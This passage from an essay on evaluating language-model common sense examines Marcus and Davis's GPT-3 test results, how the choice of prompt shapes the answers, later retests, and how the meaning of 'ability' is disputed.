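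Marcus and Davis's full record of tests makes both examples harder to interpret. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 results, and they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless", partly because they had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it handled well.

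Marcus and Davis ran most prompts at two settings. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable continuation, it wrote about sawing the door in half. With some randomness, it wrote that the table would have to be taken apart, which they counted as a success. Their essay mentions only the failure. One success in two runs is some evidence that GPT-3 could produce a sensible solution, but it also supports their complaint that GPT-3 was unreliable.

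The record also includes versions of the juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. With randomness turned off, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in the hospital all three times, and Marcus and Davis counted these as successes. But it also wrote that the person who drank grape juice died. Because it predicted serious harm in all four stories, the three successes are poor evidence that it recognized a poison. The essay reports the reworded question only for grape juice. Without the same question about bleach, we can't tell whether GPT-3 was distinguishing safe mixtures from dangerous ones or had merely become more likely to answer "safe".

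An unstated assumption may explain the deaths. Branwen argues that GPT-3 treated the details in a prompt as relevant because writers rarely describe things that don't matter. A story that mentions a cold, a lost sense of smell and a careless mistake seems to be leading up to a poisoning. Marcus and Davis wanted a realistic outcome, but their prompt didn't specify whether it was a test of common sense or the start of a story. The reworded question did specify this, so the explanation predicts the recovery. It also predicts the hospital endings, so GPT-3 could have written those without any knowledge of bleach.

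Davis later showed that a helpful prompt can have side effects. The prompt let GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions and "I don't know" when it lacked an answer. GPT-3 then dismissed three meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. When Davis reran some of the questions without mentioning "I don't know", GPT-3 got those easy questions wrong, so the option had not kept it from answering them correctly. It still dismissed the same meaningful questions, which suggests that the prompt made it reject questions too readily.

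In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander retested six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a 2022 version got four clearly right. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten (2022), Marcus agreed that newer versions were more likely to answer any given example correctly. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) asked whether OpenAI had specially fixed the publicized failures. Retesting the same prompts can't answer that, but testing new prompts of the same kind could help.

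### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of this dispute is about facts. The two sides disagreed about how often GPT-3 would succeed with a sensible prompt, whether a prompt that worked on one problem would work on others, and whether GPT-3's answers depended on what was in the glass. A tester can investigate all three questions by choosing the prompt in advance and using it on new problems, with and without the hidden constraint.

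Both sides also have reason to accept the results of such a test. Millière and Rathkopf write that a model with a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones. Marcus and Davis wanted GPT-3 to draw inferences about the world instead of repeating familiar phrases. Success on new questions would be evidence of ability by either standard, although Marcus and Davis might still ask how the model had achieved it.

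The remaining disagreement is about what "ability" means. Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in Jo's trials, but with the STAR template it usually did. If the same pattern held on new questions, and the model still recommended walking when the car wasn't needed, people could accept every result and still disagree about whether it can find hidden constraints. Some would say it can because they define ability as what a model can do under good conditions, while others would say it can't because they define ability as supplying what people leave unsaid, without being reminded.

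The more useful definition depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for everyday advice needs its score without the template, because most users won't write one. A developer deciding whether better instructions could fix the problem needs both scores.
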